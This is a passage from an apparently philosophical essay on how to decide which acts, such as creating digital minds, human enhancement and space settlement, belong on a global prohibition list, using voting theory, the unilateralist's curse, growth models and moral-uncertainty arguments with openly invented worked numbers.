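Unanimity may still be fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people may have good reasons to favor one option, as when a jury presumes that a defendant is innocent. Supporters of the short list can argue for a similar presumption against global bans, but they then have to defend that presumption and can no longer say the rule treats both sides alike.

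May's theorem also covers only two options, and real disputes often have more. Suppose voters must choose between banning digital minds, licensing them and leaving them unrestricted. A third of voters prefer a ban, then licenses, then no restrictions. Another third prefer licenses, then no restrictions, then a ban. The rest most want no restrictions, but they distrust official discretion so much that they prefer a ban to licenses. Two-thirds of voters then prefer a ban to licenses, two-thirds prefer licenses to no restrictions, and two-thirds prefer no restrictions to a ban. The 18th-century French mathematician Condorcet discovered that majority preferences can form a cycle like this. When they do, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result, so majority rule doesn't guarantee a neutral outcome either.

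### Getting one's way and getting it right

People choosing an admission rule may not know which bans will come up or which side they will be on. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked which rule would serve such a person best. A committee member is disappointed when a proposal she supports fails or one she opposes passes, and Rae looked for the number of votes required to pass a proposal that would make such disappointments as rare as possible. He assumed that each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, that members decide independently, and that all issues matter equally. Under these assumptions, the best rule is simple majority. Taylor (1969) gave a general proof of this result in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

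Rae calculated that a member of a five-person committee can expect to get her way 11 times out of 16, or about 69% of the time, under majority rule. Under unanimity, she always gets her way when she votes no, but when she votes yes she needs all four others to agree, which happens one time in 16. Her overall chance under unanimity is therefore about 53%.

Each of Rae's assumptions could fail for a global list. Rae himself noted that a conservative would mind an unwanted change more than an unwanted delay. Similarly, someone who fears a tyrannical enforcer would mind an unwanted ban more than a missing one, while someone who thinks a missing ban will lead to mass torture would mind the missing ban more. The stakes may also differ between voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey's result that a vote produces the most total benefit when each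 person's weight is proportional to what she stands to gain or lose. If 60 people would each lose one unit of well-being from a ban and 40 would each gain two, the ban does more good than harm even though most people oppose it. When a ban concerns digital minds, the beings with the most at stake may not exist yet and can't vote.

Some voters care more about finding the right answer than about getting their way. Condorcet proved that if each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and voters judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. The theorem also gives little support to a worldwide vote on morality, because people who share a faith or an ideology mostly learned their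 views from the same sources, and counting more of their votes makes the result about as reliable as those sources.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the best-known defense of unanimity in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Its sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, describes a tradeoff between the time and effort people spend reaching agreement and the harm a person suffers when the group decides against her interests. As the number of votes required goes up, the harm becomes less likely but agreement takes longer. If everyone must consent, nobody has to accept a decision that makes her worse off, but any holdout can demand large concessions for her vote. Buchanan and Tullock thought a rational person would accept a smaller majority for everyday business and insist on something close to unanimity when basic rights were at risk.

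Their argument seems to fit a global prohibition list well. Additions would be rare, so slow negotiations would matter less, and a mistaken ban could affect everyone for a very long time. Rae cautioned that it isn't clear whether anyone can add the two costs on a single scale. A more serious difficulty is that a veto protects a person only from what the group does. The same chapter measures the benefits of collective action by how much that action reduces the costs imposed by other people's private behavior. A person's power to veto bans doesn't protect her from neighbors who torment digital minds or launch a probe that could destroy the galaxy.

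Someone who wants a ban could offer to pay her neighbors to accept it, and the possibility of such deals is part of the case for requiring unanimity. But the default determines who pays. If a ban needs everyone's consent, its supporters have to pay its opponents, whereas if a majority can impose it, those who want an exemption have to pay for one. Some bargains are also impossible, because many religious people would refuse to put a price on an act they consider an abomination, and minds that don't yet exist cannot pay anyone not to create them.

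### Ganghof's reply to Gaus

Gaus, whose version of public justification tilts toward fewer laws, also argued that passing a law should require more than a simple majority. His argument distinguishes two mistakes a legislature can make. Applied to the list, a *moral false positive* is enforcing an unjustified ban, and a *moral false negative* is failing to enforce a justified one. Gaus considered false positives worse because coercion always needs a special justification.

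In *Does public reason require supermajoritarian democracy?*, Ganghof (2012) accepts most of Gaus's principles but argues that they lead to majority rule. If everyone agrees that several possible laws are all better than no law, he says, a rule that makes it hard to pass any of them is unjustified. When people disagree about which laws are better than none, Gaus's conclusion depends on a particular view of when the state coerces people. Ganghof thinks legislators who pass a law only authorize coercion, which begins later and continues as long as officials enforce the law.

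His example is a tax rate that a legislature wants to cut from 80% to 20%. A supermajority rule would make the cut difficult and so protect the more coercive law. For consistency, a minority of, say, 35% that can block new coercion should also be able to repeal old coercion. Unanimity can therefore work in two ways for the short list. If a ban needs unanimous consent both to enter the list and to leave it, the rule protects whatever people decided first. If a single major objector can remove a ban at any time, the rule protects permission. Only the second rule consistently favors a permissive outlook, but it would also let one government or creed remove the ban on engineered plagues.

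Gaus also holds that people may act freely without justifying themselves, but that someone whose act harms another person must justify continuing it. Ganghof infers that a vote should have two stages. In the first, a minority could veto the finding that an act is harmful. If the group did find harm, the rules in the second stage should favor regulation. He doubts this would work, because legislators who feared strict regulation of banks, for example, would deny at the first stage that the banks were doing any harm. An enforcer's designers would face the same problem, since a country with a large digital-mind industry would have a strong reason to deny that the minds could suffer.

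Reasonable people can therefore disagree about whether any bias against new laws is justified. Gaus also held in his earlier work that inequalities in political power need a conclusive justification. Ganghof concludes that if public reason supports any specific procedure, that procedure must be majority rule or another neutral one. He makes an exception for structural minorities, which keep losing votes because the same majority always opposes them. Gaus later stopped relying on political equality, and Ganghof grants that without it a supermajority rule becomes one defensible preference among others.

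### Four groups and three bans

Suppose the world contains four groups. Group A, with 10% of the people, wants no bans. Groups B, C and D have 30% each, and each wants a different pair of the three proposed bans, so 60% of the world supports each ban. If a ban fails the vote, the practice it targets stays legal.

| Group | Share of people | Wants to ban | Gets its way under unanimity | Gets its way under majority rule |
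|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | Nothing | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| B | 30% | Digital minds, enhancement | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| C | 30% | Digital minds, space settlement | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| D | 30% | Enhancement, space settlement | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Under unanimity all three acts stay legal, so Group A gets everything it wanted, while each of the other groups gets its way only on the one act it was happy to allow. Under majority rule all three bans pass, and A loses on all three. On average, people get their way on 40% of the questions under unanimity and 60% under majority rule, but neither rule is neutral in effect. Majority rule also makes A the kind of structural minority for which Ganghof makes his exception.

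Combining the bans would not help. If B, C and D care equally about every question, each prefers all three bans to none, because it would get its way on two questions instead of one. Therefore, 90% of the world would support a package of all three, but A could still block it.

The result under unanimity depends on the default. If all three acts were illegal until everyone agreed to allow them, unanimity would give the same results as majority rule does in the table, and A would get nothing.

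A lottery would give the groups more equal results. Suppose officials draw one person at random and adopt the whole list her group wants. A's list has a 10% chance of winning, and each of the other lists has a 30% chance. On average, A would get its way on 1.2 of the three questions, and B, C and D on 1.6 each. Few people would want a lottery to decide the future of the galaxy, but the example shows that a rule can come much closer to neutrality of effect than unanimity or majority rule does here.

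The table counts every rule equally, but a group might win on a rule it hardly cares about. B, for example, may care a lot about digital minds and only a little about enhancement. The table also covers only the vote, whereas the strong claim is about what people do afterward with the acts that remain legal.

### When one actor is enough

Some acts affect everyone even if only one community performs them. Suppose ten communities can each launch a risky space probe, and each has a 10% chance of deciding to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one launches is about 65%. With 20 communities, it rises to 88%. The chance also grows over time. If ten communities each have only a 1% chance of acting in any given year, the chance that at least one acts within 50 years is over 99%.

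Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They considered a group of well-meaning people who can each take some action alone, such as publishing dangerous research. Each person estimates how good the action would be, with some error. The action happens if even one person thinks it is worthwhile, so the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, and that estimate is likely to be too high. The bigger the group, the more likely somebody is to do harm by mistake.

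The 10% in the example could come from such errors. Suppose the launch has a true value of −1.28, on a scale where estimates are normally distributed around the truth with a standard deviation of 1. Each community then has about a 10% chance of thinking the launch would do good. All ten may be careful, and most will judge the launch correctly, but it is still more likely than not that at least one will go ahead.

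Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position conform to the group's judgment. They could pool their evidence before anyone acts, or treat the fact that nobody else has acted as a sign that they may be wrong. A global ban would force them to conform, but the short list omits any ban that adherents of even one major value system oppose.

Their paper also covers the reverse case, in which any member of a group can spoil a project that needs everyone. Useful projects then fail too often, because the most pessimistic estimate decides. A ban that requires unanimous support is such a project. If a ban is justified and each of ten value systems has a 10% chance of mistakenly rejecting it, it has a 65% chance of failing. If ten communities are then free to act with the odds given above, the chance that the justified ban fails and someone performs the act is about 42%. But unanimity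 is very good at keeping out unjustified bans. If each of the ten value systems had a 50% chance of mistakenly accepting such a ban, only about one in a thousand would pass.

The curse applies best to settling space, where Forethought worries that a single rogue colony might destroy everything within its reach. It applies much less well to human enhancement. If one community in ten lets its members alter their bodies, the other nine are not enhanced, and the effects grow with the number of people who take part. Digital minds are in between. A laboratory that creates one unhappy mind has done wrong on a small scale, but if the software leaks, it can be copied anywhere.

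The curse also requires people to be mistaken about something. A community that settles a galaxy because it values a full universe may have made no error about the consequences, even if its neighbors find the result appalling. Their values conflict, and pooling evidence won't resolve that unless one side is wrong about morality in a way that evidence or argument could reveal. Even when the disagreement is about facts, the 65% figure assumes that the communities decide independently. If all ten relied on the same scientific report, they would probably all launch or all hold back, and the risk would be close to the 10% chance that the report was wrong. The curse also matters less when others can quickly undo the act.

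### When one group grows faster

Most versions of the strong claim are about growth. Suppose a group with 10% of the world's people or wealth grows by 3% a year while everyone else grows by 1%. The ratio of the group to everyone else starts at one to nine and rises by a factor of 1.03/1.01 each year. The two are equal when (1.03/1.01)^t = 9, which takes about 112 years. After 200 years the group has roughly 85% of the total, without conquering anyone and possibly without persuading anyone.

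Digital minds could shorten this considerably. If a population of copies with 10% of the world's wealth doubled its holdings every year while everyone else's stayed the same, it would have half of all wealth in a little over three years. Even a population that began with a millionth of the world's wealth would need about 20 years.

This result assumes that the difference in growth lasts, that the growing group keeps its values, and that the permissive outlook itself causes the faster growth. Relaxing the second assumption even a little makes a large difference. If 2% of the fast-growing group left each year to join the rest of the world, its net growth would fall to 1% and its share would slowly decline from the original 10%.

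The third assumption is the weakest for human societies. According to researchers at Elizabethtown College, the number of Amish people in North America doubles about every 20 years, or grows about 3.5% a year. The Amish reject many modern technologies but don't try to ban them for everyone. If they kept growing at that rate under a permissive rule, a shrinking share of people would want to enhance themselves or build digital minds.

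*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) examines what competition might do to values in general, and argues against assuming that evolution tends to produce things worth having. In one scenario, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient standard modules, until a highly productive economy has no conscious beings left in it. In another, minds remain conscious but give up play, art and conversation, because those who only work outcompete them. Bostrom thought that only a singleton could reliably prevent such outcomes, by changing incentives, for example by taxing some ways of life and subsidizing others. A minimal enforcer would be powerful enough to do this, but its mandate would forbid it.

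The economist Robin Hanson applied a similar argument to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Colonists who reach a new star system can stay and enjoy it or use its resources to launch more probes. Nothing travels faster than light, so those who stop cannot catch up with those who go on. After many generations, the settlers at the frontier descend from whoever spread fastest, regardless of what the first colonists valued. Hanson used this selection effect to predict how long colonists would stay in each place, how many probes they would send out, and how far and fast the probes would travel.

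His reasoning applies only to the frontier, and societies behind it might live differently. It also assumes that nobody controls who may settle where. Colonists who value art or prayer could put them off until the race was over, if they trusted their descendants to remember why they had joined the race.

### Competition among AIs

AI systems might compete more intensely than people do, because they can copy themselves and modify their own minds. In a 2026 essay that he describes as wildly speculative, the AI researcher Beren Millidge asks how much variety would survive. His model gives each *policy*, a complete set of rules for acting in every situation, a score S for how well it survives. The policy's share of the population is proportional to e^(βS), where β is the strength of selection. A policy that scores 1 point higher than another is about 10% more common when β is 0.1 and nearly 150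 times as common when β is 5. As β grows without limit, only the highest-scoring policy remains.

In this simple model, differences last only if they don't affect how well an AI competes or if selection isn't strict enough to remove them. For example, a belief about the afterlife that had no effect on competition could persist forever, while a belief that forbade copying would eventually disappear.

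However, fierce competition in nature has not produced one supreme organism. Millidge attributes this mainly to *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a strategy works less well as it becomes more common. A predator that becomes very good at hunting reduces its own food supply, and its prey evolve defenses specific to it. Its success also creates an opening for species that can resist it. Stronger selection can then keep the mixture of strategies stable, because it quickly reverses any departure from it. If AI societies work this way, no single outlook would necessarily take over.

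The balance breaks down if some trait is an advantage in every situation. Millidge thinks general intelligence might be one, since humans cannot outfight a bear but can build machine guns. A more intelligent agent might be able to use every strategy available to a less intelligent one, and more. For this to hold without limit, greater intelligence would have to require few extra resources, one general mind would have to match every specialist, and arriving first would have to give no advantage. Millidge notes that someone cleverer than the president could copy everything the president does, but nobody would obey. If all these conditions held, a single mind might fill every niche with specialists of its own. Those specialists would do many different jobs but share one set of aims, which need not be permissive.

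A traditional community can usually copy a rival's better crops or computers without giving up its beliefs, but it cannot copy a rival's digital workforce if it believes that creating digital minds is wrong. Digital minds supply labor, enhancement might supply ability, and space supplies materials and energy. People with restrictive outlooks would therefore give up some of the most powerful means of growth, which makes the strong claim more plausible for the disputed bans than for most moral disagreements.

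### Digital minds as voters

Permission might also be hard to reverse. Suppose a country has 100 million voters, of whom 60 million want to ban the creation of digital minds. While the ban is under discussion, a company creates digital minds that can vote and that all oppose the ban. Once there are 20 million of them, supporters of the ban have only half the votes. If the company starts with a thousand minds and doubles the number every month, it reaches 20 million in about 15 months.

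Such a bloc could change more than one law. Shulman and Bostrom point out that under ordinary democratic principles, an enormous supermajority of digital minds would be entitled to control welfare payments and the property system. Under a global unanimity rule, digital minds could veto any future ban without a majority, once enough of them shared an outlook for it to count as a major value system.

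Before digital minds exist, a ban on creating them restricts engineers and companies. Afterward, it may stop existing digital minds from reproducing, and Shulman and Bostrom note that a similar restriction on humans would infringe on reproductive liberty. A world that starts with a ban can still allow digital minds later if its rules permit repeal, but one that starts with permission may need the agreement of existing digital minds to impose a ban.

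This model assumes that digital minds get full votes as soon as they exist, but no society would have to grant them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a person who copied herself might have to share her one vote with the copies. Under that rule, creating 20 million minds would not change the influence of the company's owners in the example, and support for the ban would stay at 60%.

The model also assumes that digital minds want more digital minds, which may not be true. Shulman and Bostrom expect that unlimited copying could push wages down to what it costs to run a machine, and that companies might erase older minds to make room for newer versions. Minds in that position would have strong reasons to vote for a limit on creating more.

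Developers might also choose how digital minds vote. Shulman and Bostrom consider building a supermajority of happy digital minds who want to preserve humans' rights and property, though they ask whether it is acceptable to engineer someone's consent in advance. A religious government with no objection to digital minds could use the same method to produce millions of loyal believers who want to ban enhancement everywhere.

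### When permissive values would not take over

If all groups grow at the same rate, their shares never change. A small difference in growth takes a long time to matter. If the 10% group grew by 1.1% a year and everyone else by 1%, it would need about 2,200 years to reach half the total, and few value systems have lasted that long without changing. Equal growth does not remove the unilateralist's curse, because even a community that never grows can launch a dangerous probe.

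Guaranteed shares of resources would limit what a fast-growing group could take. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds, and giving digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. The last option is about 99.99% as good as possible for someone who wants the greatest total happiness. They think it might also be over 90% as good as possible for ordinary humans, because digital minds could make the world so rich that 0.01% would be far more than humanity has today. Permissive values could then dominate the universe, whether measured in minds or galaxies, without depriving anyone of a good life.

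Whether a small guaranteed share would satisfy people with restrictive outlooks depends on what they want. It may be enough for someone who wants to raise her children in a traditional community, but someone who wants to prevent the torture of digital minds gains nothing from it, because the torture would take place in the other 99.99%.

Effective borders could protect the traditional community even if its neighbors grew much faster. The minimal enforcer would forbid invasion, so the community could keep its own laws as long as it controlled who moved in and who could vote. It would still have to persuade its children to stay, and the enforcer would have no mandate to help with that. Borders also would not protect it from a colony whose experiment could destroy everything within reach.

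## The moral-uncertainty case for including a contested ban

People who draw up a prohibition list may not know which side of a moral dispute is right. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) illustrates this doubt with Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do in either case, but she doesn't know what she ought to do because she is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers. The designers of a global list could be in the same position about digital minds, even if engineers had answered every technical question about them.

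One response is to treat moral doubt like any other risk. A homeowner buys fire insurance even though the house will probably never burn down, because a fire would cost far more than the premium. Similarly, designers might include a ban they think is probably unjustified, because leaving it out would be a terrible mistake if it turned out to be justified.

### A ban that is probably a mistake

The rule that MacAskill and colleagues defend for most cases is to maximize *expected choiceworthiness*. The choiceworthiness of an option under a moral theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. A person's *credence* in a theory is how confident she is that it is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected choiceworthiness of option A is

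EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(A)

where pᵢ is the credence in theory i and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A under that theory. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the designers have a 10% credence that creating digital minds is a catastrophe, in which case allowing it would result in a loss of 1,000. They have a 90% credence that it is harmless or good, in which case a ban would waste something of value, for a loss of 50.

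| | If creating them is a catastrophe (10%) | If a ban is a waste (90%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow digital minds | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Ban digital minds | 0 | 50 | 45 |

The ban has the smaller expected loss, so the rule favors it, although the designers are 90% confident that it is a mistake.

More generally, let p be the credence that the act is a catastrophe, C the loss from allowing it if it is one, and W the loss from banning it if it isn't. Banning has the lower expected loss when p × C > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently when p > W/(W + C). With the numbers above, that means any credence over 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. At a credence of 10%, C must be more than nine times W for the ban to be the better choice. At 1%, it must be more than 99 times W.

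C should include only the harm that a global ban would prevent. If national laws would stop three-quarters of that harm anyway, C falls to 250, the expected loss from silence falls to 25, and silence becomes the better choice. The result can also reverse if the permissive side sees the ban itself as a catastrophe, because W is then no longer small.

### Whether an undisputed list is safe

In *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, Barrett and Schmidt (2024) ask whether moral uncertainty supports the principle that a government may enforce a law only if it can justify that law to every reasonable person. They write about ordinary governments and do not discuss digital minds, human enhancement or space settlement, so applying their argument to a global enforcer extends it in a way they might not accept. However, a list limited to undisputed bans follows nearly the same principle.

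They begin with an argument they find in early form in Rawls and Gaus. Suppose that for any proposed law, at least one reasonable person correctly judges whether it is justified. If a law is unjustified, that person will reject it. So a government that enforces only laws no reasonable person rejects will never enforce an unjustified one, which makes undisputed laws "safe".

This argument shows how to avoid moral false positives (unjustified bans) but leaves out moral false negatives (failures to adopt justified bans). If only false positives mattered, the safest list would be empty. A strict rule makes false negatives more common because one mistaken objector is enough to block a justified law.

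The argument also leaves out how bad each mistake would be. A list that omits bans on digital minds, enhancement and space settlement can't wrongly prohibit any of them, but it may wrongly allow all three, and the harm could be trivial or terrible. In the worked example, omitting the ban avoids a 90% chance of losing 50 but creates a 10% chance of losing 1,000.

A defender of the short list can reply that designers need a policy, which doesn't have to give the best answer in every case. Barrett and Schmidt offer the analogy of a government that never tortures anyone. Torture might save an enormous number of lives in some rare situation, but officials allowed to look for such situations could do far more harm than a strict prohibition would. Leaving every contested ban off the list might likewise be the best policy overall, even if it sometimes led to a bad result. That depends on how often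 and how badly the policy would go wrong.

### Four reasons for restraint

Barrett and Schmidt offer four considerations in favor of not enforcing disputed laws.

When reasonable people think a law is unjustified, they have a significant chance of being right. Shulman and Bostrom's case for the value of digital lives gives designers some reason to doubt a flat ban on creating them. Thoughtful defenders of enhancement and space settlement give them similar reason to doubt bans on those. But other thoughtful people support these bans, and they might be right instead. Barrett and Schmidt accept that this consideration carries little weight on its own.

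Public justification might also matter for its own sake. Some philosophers think it is disrespectful or authoritarian to impose a law on people who have good reason to reject it, and others think it damages trust or provokes resistance. They could be wrong, but public justification isn't bad in itself on any plausible theory, so an uncertain person should give it some weight. A disputed ban therefore has a drawback even if it is justified. For a global list, the most serious drawback may be that some countries refuse to accept the enforcer.

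The third consideration is a presumption against coercion. Many theories hold that coercion needs special justification, or that wrongful acts are worse than wrongful omissions, and no plausible theory holds the reverse. The presumption is strongest against a ban on enhancement, because enforcing it would mean stopping adults from altering their own bodies. It is weaker for digital minds, because an enforcer that forbids invasion also protects the owners of those minds, so leaving the ban off the list is not purely an omission.

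Modest weights for these considerations could change the answer in the worked case. Suppose that imposing any disputed ban adds a loss of 20 from disrespect and resistance, whether or not the ban is justified, and that wrongful coercion counts double, which raises the waste from 50 to 100. The expected loss from the ban becomes 0.9 × 100 + 20 = 110, so allowing digital minds, with an expected loss of 100, is slightly better. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the expected loss from allowing them would be 200, and the ban would again be better.

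The last consideration depends on how much agreement the principle requires. Many versions, like Gaus's, require only that everyone find a law better than nothing, or at least tolerable. Fewer justified laws fail this weaker test, and any law that does fail is one somebody considers terrible, so enforcing it is a more serious risk.

Barrett and Schmidt illustrate this with two people who both think having no law on some subject would be disastrous and Law 1 would be acceptable. One thinks Law 2 is great and Law 3 disastrous, and the other thinks the opposite. Someone with about 50% credence in each person's view should probably choose Law 1, though it is neither person's favorite. Similarly, a ban on creating digital minds in order to torture them might be minimally acceptable where a ban on creating them at all would not. The same might be true of a ban on altering people without their consent,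 compared with a ban on all enhancement, or of a ban on experiments that could destroy a galaxy, compared with a ban on leaving the solar system.

### The meat tax and the beings who may not count

These considerations would be enough to support the short list if the bans it omitted never mattered very much. There is some reason to expect this, because laws that prevent disasters would rarely be in dispute. No reasonable person rejects the laws that prevent widespread carnage, and something very bad is usually bad for many reasons, so people with different moral views can all see that it is bad.

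Barrett and Schmidt give a counterexample in which a government is confident that animal suffering matters and that a tax on meat would prevent a huge amount of it. If the government is wrong, the tax does relatively little harm. Some reasonable people still reject the tax because they think animals have no moral status and resent the moralizing. A government that waits for their agreement may allow a disaster. A lower bar for agreement doesn't solve the problem, because the government could consider a series of increasingly strict laws, each sparing more animals. At some point, people who think animals don't matter will find the law intolerable, while anyone who thinks it reasonably likely that animals matter will still consider it far better than no law.

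Barrett and Schmidt conclude that such cases are systematic. The expectation that disasters produce agreement tends to fail when people disagree about whether a consideration matters at all, not just how much. Other examples are disputes over what a state owes to people in distant countries or in the far future. These cases involve huge numbers of individuals, and on many theories a wrong is worse the more individuals it affects.

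This kind of disagreement is different because someone who gives animals' pain no weight will not support the tax however many suffer, whereas someone who gives it a hundredth of the weight of human pain will support the tax once enough animals are suffering.

The dispute over digital minds is similar. To a person who believes that no machine can have interests, a ban has only downsides, whether companies create ten such minds or ten trillion. If the list's designers think there is a 10% chance that the minds matter morally, their expected loss from leaving the ban off the list grows in proportion to the number of minds mistreated. But under a unanimity rule, the person who thinks machines don't matter can still block the ban.

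Enhancement is mostly unlike this, because people disagree about what is good for the adults who would alter themselves, not about whether those adults matter morally. If a treatment left most of its users in agony, nearly all of its defenders would change their minds. The case for overriding an objection is therefore much weaker. It is stronger when parents edit embryos, because some people deny that we have duties to those who don't exist yet.

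Space settlement raises both empirical and moral disagreements. Nobody doubts that destroying an inhabited galaxy would be a disaster, so disputes about that danger are mainly about how likely it is, and better physics might settle them. But if the worry is that colonists will create vast numbers of suffering animals or digital minds, people also disagree about whether those beings matter morally.

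### A principle that high stakes can override

Defenders of a strict rule could try to save it by no longer counting some objectors as reasonable. Barrett and Schmidt reject this for people who deny that animals have moral status, because that view has a real chance of being right and serious philosophers defend it. They also consider requiring reasonable people to have some doubt about their own views. Someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance that factory farming is wrong should still find it disastrous in expectation, since it kills more than 100 billion animals a year. But this follows only if she weighs the stakes, and many people seem to act on whatever view they find most likely. Excluding them would leave a "public" made up mostly of academic philosophers. By the same reasoning, the designers of a global list couldn't dismiss as unreasonable an engineer who is sure that machines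 feel nothing, or a theologian who is sure that enhancement is a grave error.

Barrett and Schmidt prefer to weaken the principle so that governments treat public justification as a weighty reason that very high stakes can override. In the version they find most plausible, the reason against a law is stronger when more reasonable people object and when their objections are more serious. A global list built this way would have no fixed veto. A ban that a few people mildly disliked could enter fairly easily, while one that half the world abhorred would have to prevent an enormous expected harm. A ban on creating digital minds that can suffer might qualify, but a ban on adults enhancing themselves probably would not.

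Weighing bans this way also allows arguments that Lister's reasons version of public justification excludes. Barrett and Schmidt point out that ignoring a moral reason because some people don't share it means treating it as having no chance of being correct. The belief that only God may create minds would therefore have some weight, even though many people reject it.

It is less clear whose credences the designers should use. Barrett and Schmidt mention three possibilities: the actual credences of a particular person, the range of credences it would be rational to hold, and some combination of a whole society's beliefs. They don't choose between these or say which institutions could apply their principle. Both gaps matter more for a global enforcer than for a state. If a third of humanity thinks digital minds are a catastrophe, it doesn't follow that the probability is one in three, and no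 one has the authority to announce the right figure. Blocs would also have an incentive to exaggerate, since under this rule they would win bans by describing whatever they dislike as catastrophic.

### Prohibition as criminal law

A prohibition list resembles a criminal code, so it carries the same risk of banning the wrong things. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Criminal Law*, Barry and Tomlin distinguish deciding whether to have an abortion from deciding whether to ban it. A woman who thinks abortion is probably permissible, but might be as bad as killing a toddler, may have a strong reason not to have one herself. A legislator who shares her view must also consider the burden a ban would place on other people. Similarly, a programmer might refuse to create a digital mind and still oppose a ban on creating them.

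Barry and Tomlin also ask what legislators would owe people if the restrictive view were true. Suppose creating digital minds is wrong but the enforcer has no duty to stop it. Leaving the ban off the list is then permissible on either view, but including it is wrong if the permissive view is true. Expected choiceworthiness therefore favors leaving it off, however small the chance that the ban is unjustified. They call this a *nesting case*. The stakes on both sides have to be compared only if the enforcer would do wrong by failing to act when the restrictive view is true, which they call a *cross-condemning case*.

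The worked case assumes that the enforcer has a duty to prevent the contested act by force, because it assigns a loss of 1,000 to leaving the ban off the list if the restrictive view is true. That assumption is plausible if digital minds can be victims, since a state that failed to outlaw the killing of innocent people would seriously wrong them. It is much less plausible for enhancement, because even a religious critic of enhancement may not think anyone has a duty to prevent it by force. If no one has that duty, the enforcer does nothing wrong by leaving the ban off, and the case for including it fails.

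Even where such a duty exists, criminal law gives reasons for caution about bans. Punishing people for permissible acts takes away their liberty and marks them as wrongdoers in the name of justice. Barry and Tomlin cite the 18th-century jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If the designers of the list treated a wrongful ban as ten times as bad as a wrongful omission of the same size, W in the worked case would rise from 50 to 500. The ban would then have an expected loss of 450, against 100 for silence, and would be the better choice only if the credence in catastrophe were above one-third.

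But the comparison with Blackstone is imperfect. He was concerned with punishment, and a global enforcer might stop an act without punishing anyone. Barry and Tomlin add that people can avoid punishment under a bad law by obeying it, but obeying the law doesn't protect someone from being convicted of a crime she didn't commit. And when a guilty person goes free, the crime has already happened, whereas a missing ban leaves future victims unprotected.

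Barry and Tomlin also think there is good reason to reject ordinary majority voting, because it ignores how unsure the voters are. If 51% of legislators are each 51% confident that a ban is permissible and the rest have no confidence that it is, the ban passes although the average confidence is only 26%. This example may also make the worked case look alarming, since the ban wins there with a credence of just 10% in the view that supports it. A defender of expected choiceworthiness can answer that an average credence doesn't measure how bad either mistake would be.

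### Comparing losses across theories

The worked case puts 1,000 and 50 on the same scale, although the numbers come from different moral theories. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, describes someone who can push one person in front of a train to stop it from hitting five. Utilitarians think she must push, and Kantians think she must not. It is very hard to say whether letting five die is as bad for a utilitarian as killing one is for a Kantian.

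Some theories only rank options, without measuring how far apart they are. Others also compare the gaps between options, but as MacAskill and colleagues explain, multiplying all of such a theory's values by the same positive number doesn't change the theory. Dividing the restrictive theory's values by four would reduce the loss of 1,000 to 250, and silence would then have the lower expected loss in the worked case, 25 against 45. Without a reason to prefer one scale to the other, the result is arbitrary.

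One reply is that the comparison takes place in a single person's mind. Barry and Tomlin suggest that someone torn between two theories may know how much is at stake under each, even if neither theory provides a way to convert its stakes into the other's. This reply works better for an individual than for a global body whose members are mostly certain of opposing views.

There is a better reply for digital minds, because the two sides often agree about how bad suffering is and disagree only about whether a digital mind's suffering counts. Someone with a 10% credence that a digital mind's agony matters as much as a human's can compare it directly with other harms. A similar comparison is possible when the worry about a space colony is that it might kill people. Comparison is much harder for enhancement, where one side may care about the sanctity of human nature and the other about health and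 pleasure.

Some methods avoid comparing the theories' values directly, for example by modeling the decision as a bargain or vote between theories. Another method, variance normalization, rescales each theory's values to have the same variance. With only two options, the gap between banning and allowing is then the same size under both theories, so the theory with 90% probability wins and digital minds stay legal. The choice of method can therefore decide whether a ban enters the list.

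### Acting on the most likely theory

The simplest way to avoid comparing stakes is to act on whichever theory one finds most credible. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that this rule produces consistent choices over time. It also argues that the rule's main rivals either need a non-arbitrary way to compare theories or can lead people to make a series of choices that leaves them worse off by their own standards.

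In the worked case, the rule would allow digital minds. But it has no general bias toward permission, because designers who found a restrictive theory most credible would have to adopt the ban, even if they were barely convinced and the ban might do great harm.

The rule's result can also depend on how finely someone divides the theories. Suppose the 90% credence in the permissive view is spread over ten theories, each with a different reason why creating digital minds is acceptable. Each gets 9%, so the restrictive theory, at 10%, has more credence than any other, and designers who follow the rule would include a ban that they are 90% sure is wrong. They could avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be right, whatever the reason. But they would then have to allow digital minds if they were 51% confident that creating them was harmless and 49% confident that it was mass torture.

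Gustafsson himself later raised a more serious problem in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. He argues that following one's favorite theory can lead to a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory one takes seriously. For example, people might change their minds between decisions. A generation that favors the permissive theory allows digital minds, a gain of 50 under that theory and a loss of 1,000 under the restrictive one. The next generation favors the restrictive theory and bans something else, a gain of 50 under that theory and a loss of 1,000 under the permissive one. Together, the two decisions are 950 worse than the opposite choices under both theories. Gustafsson finds the same kind of problem in other methods that avoid comparing stakes, including variance normalization.

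### Whether moral doubt should matter at all

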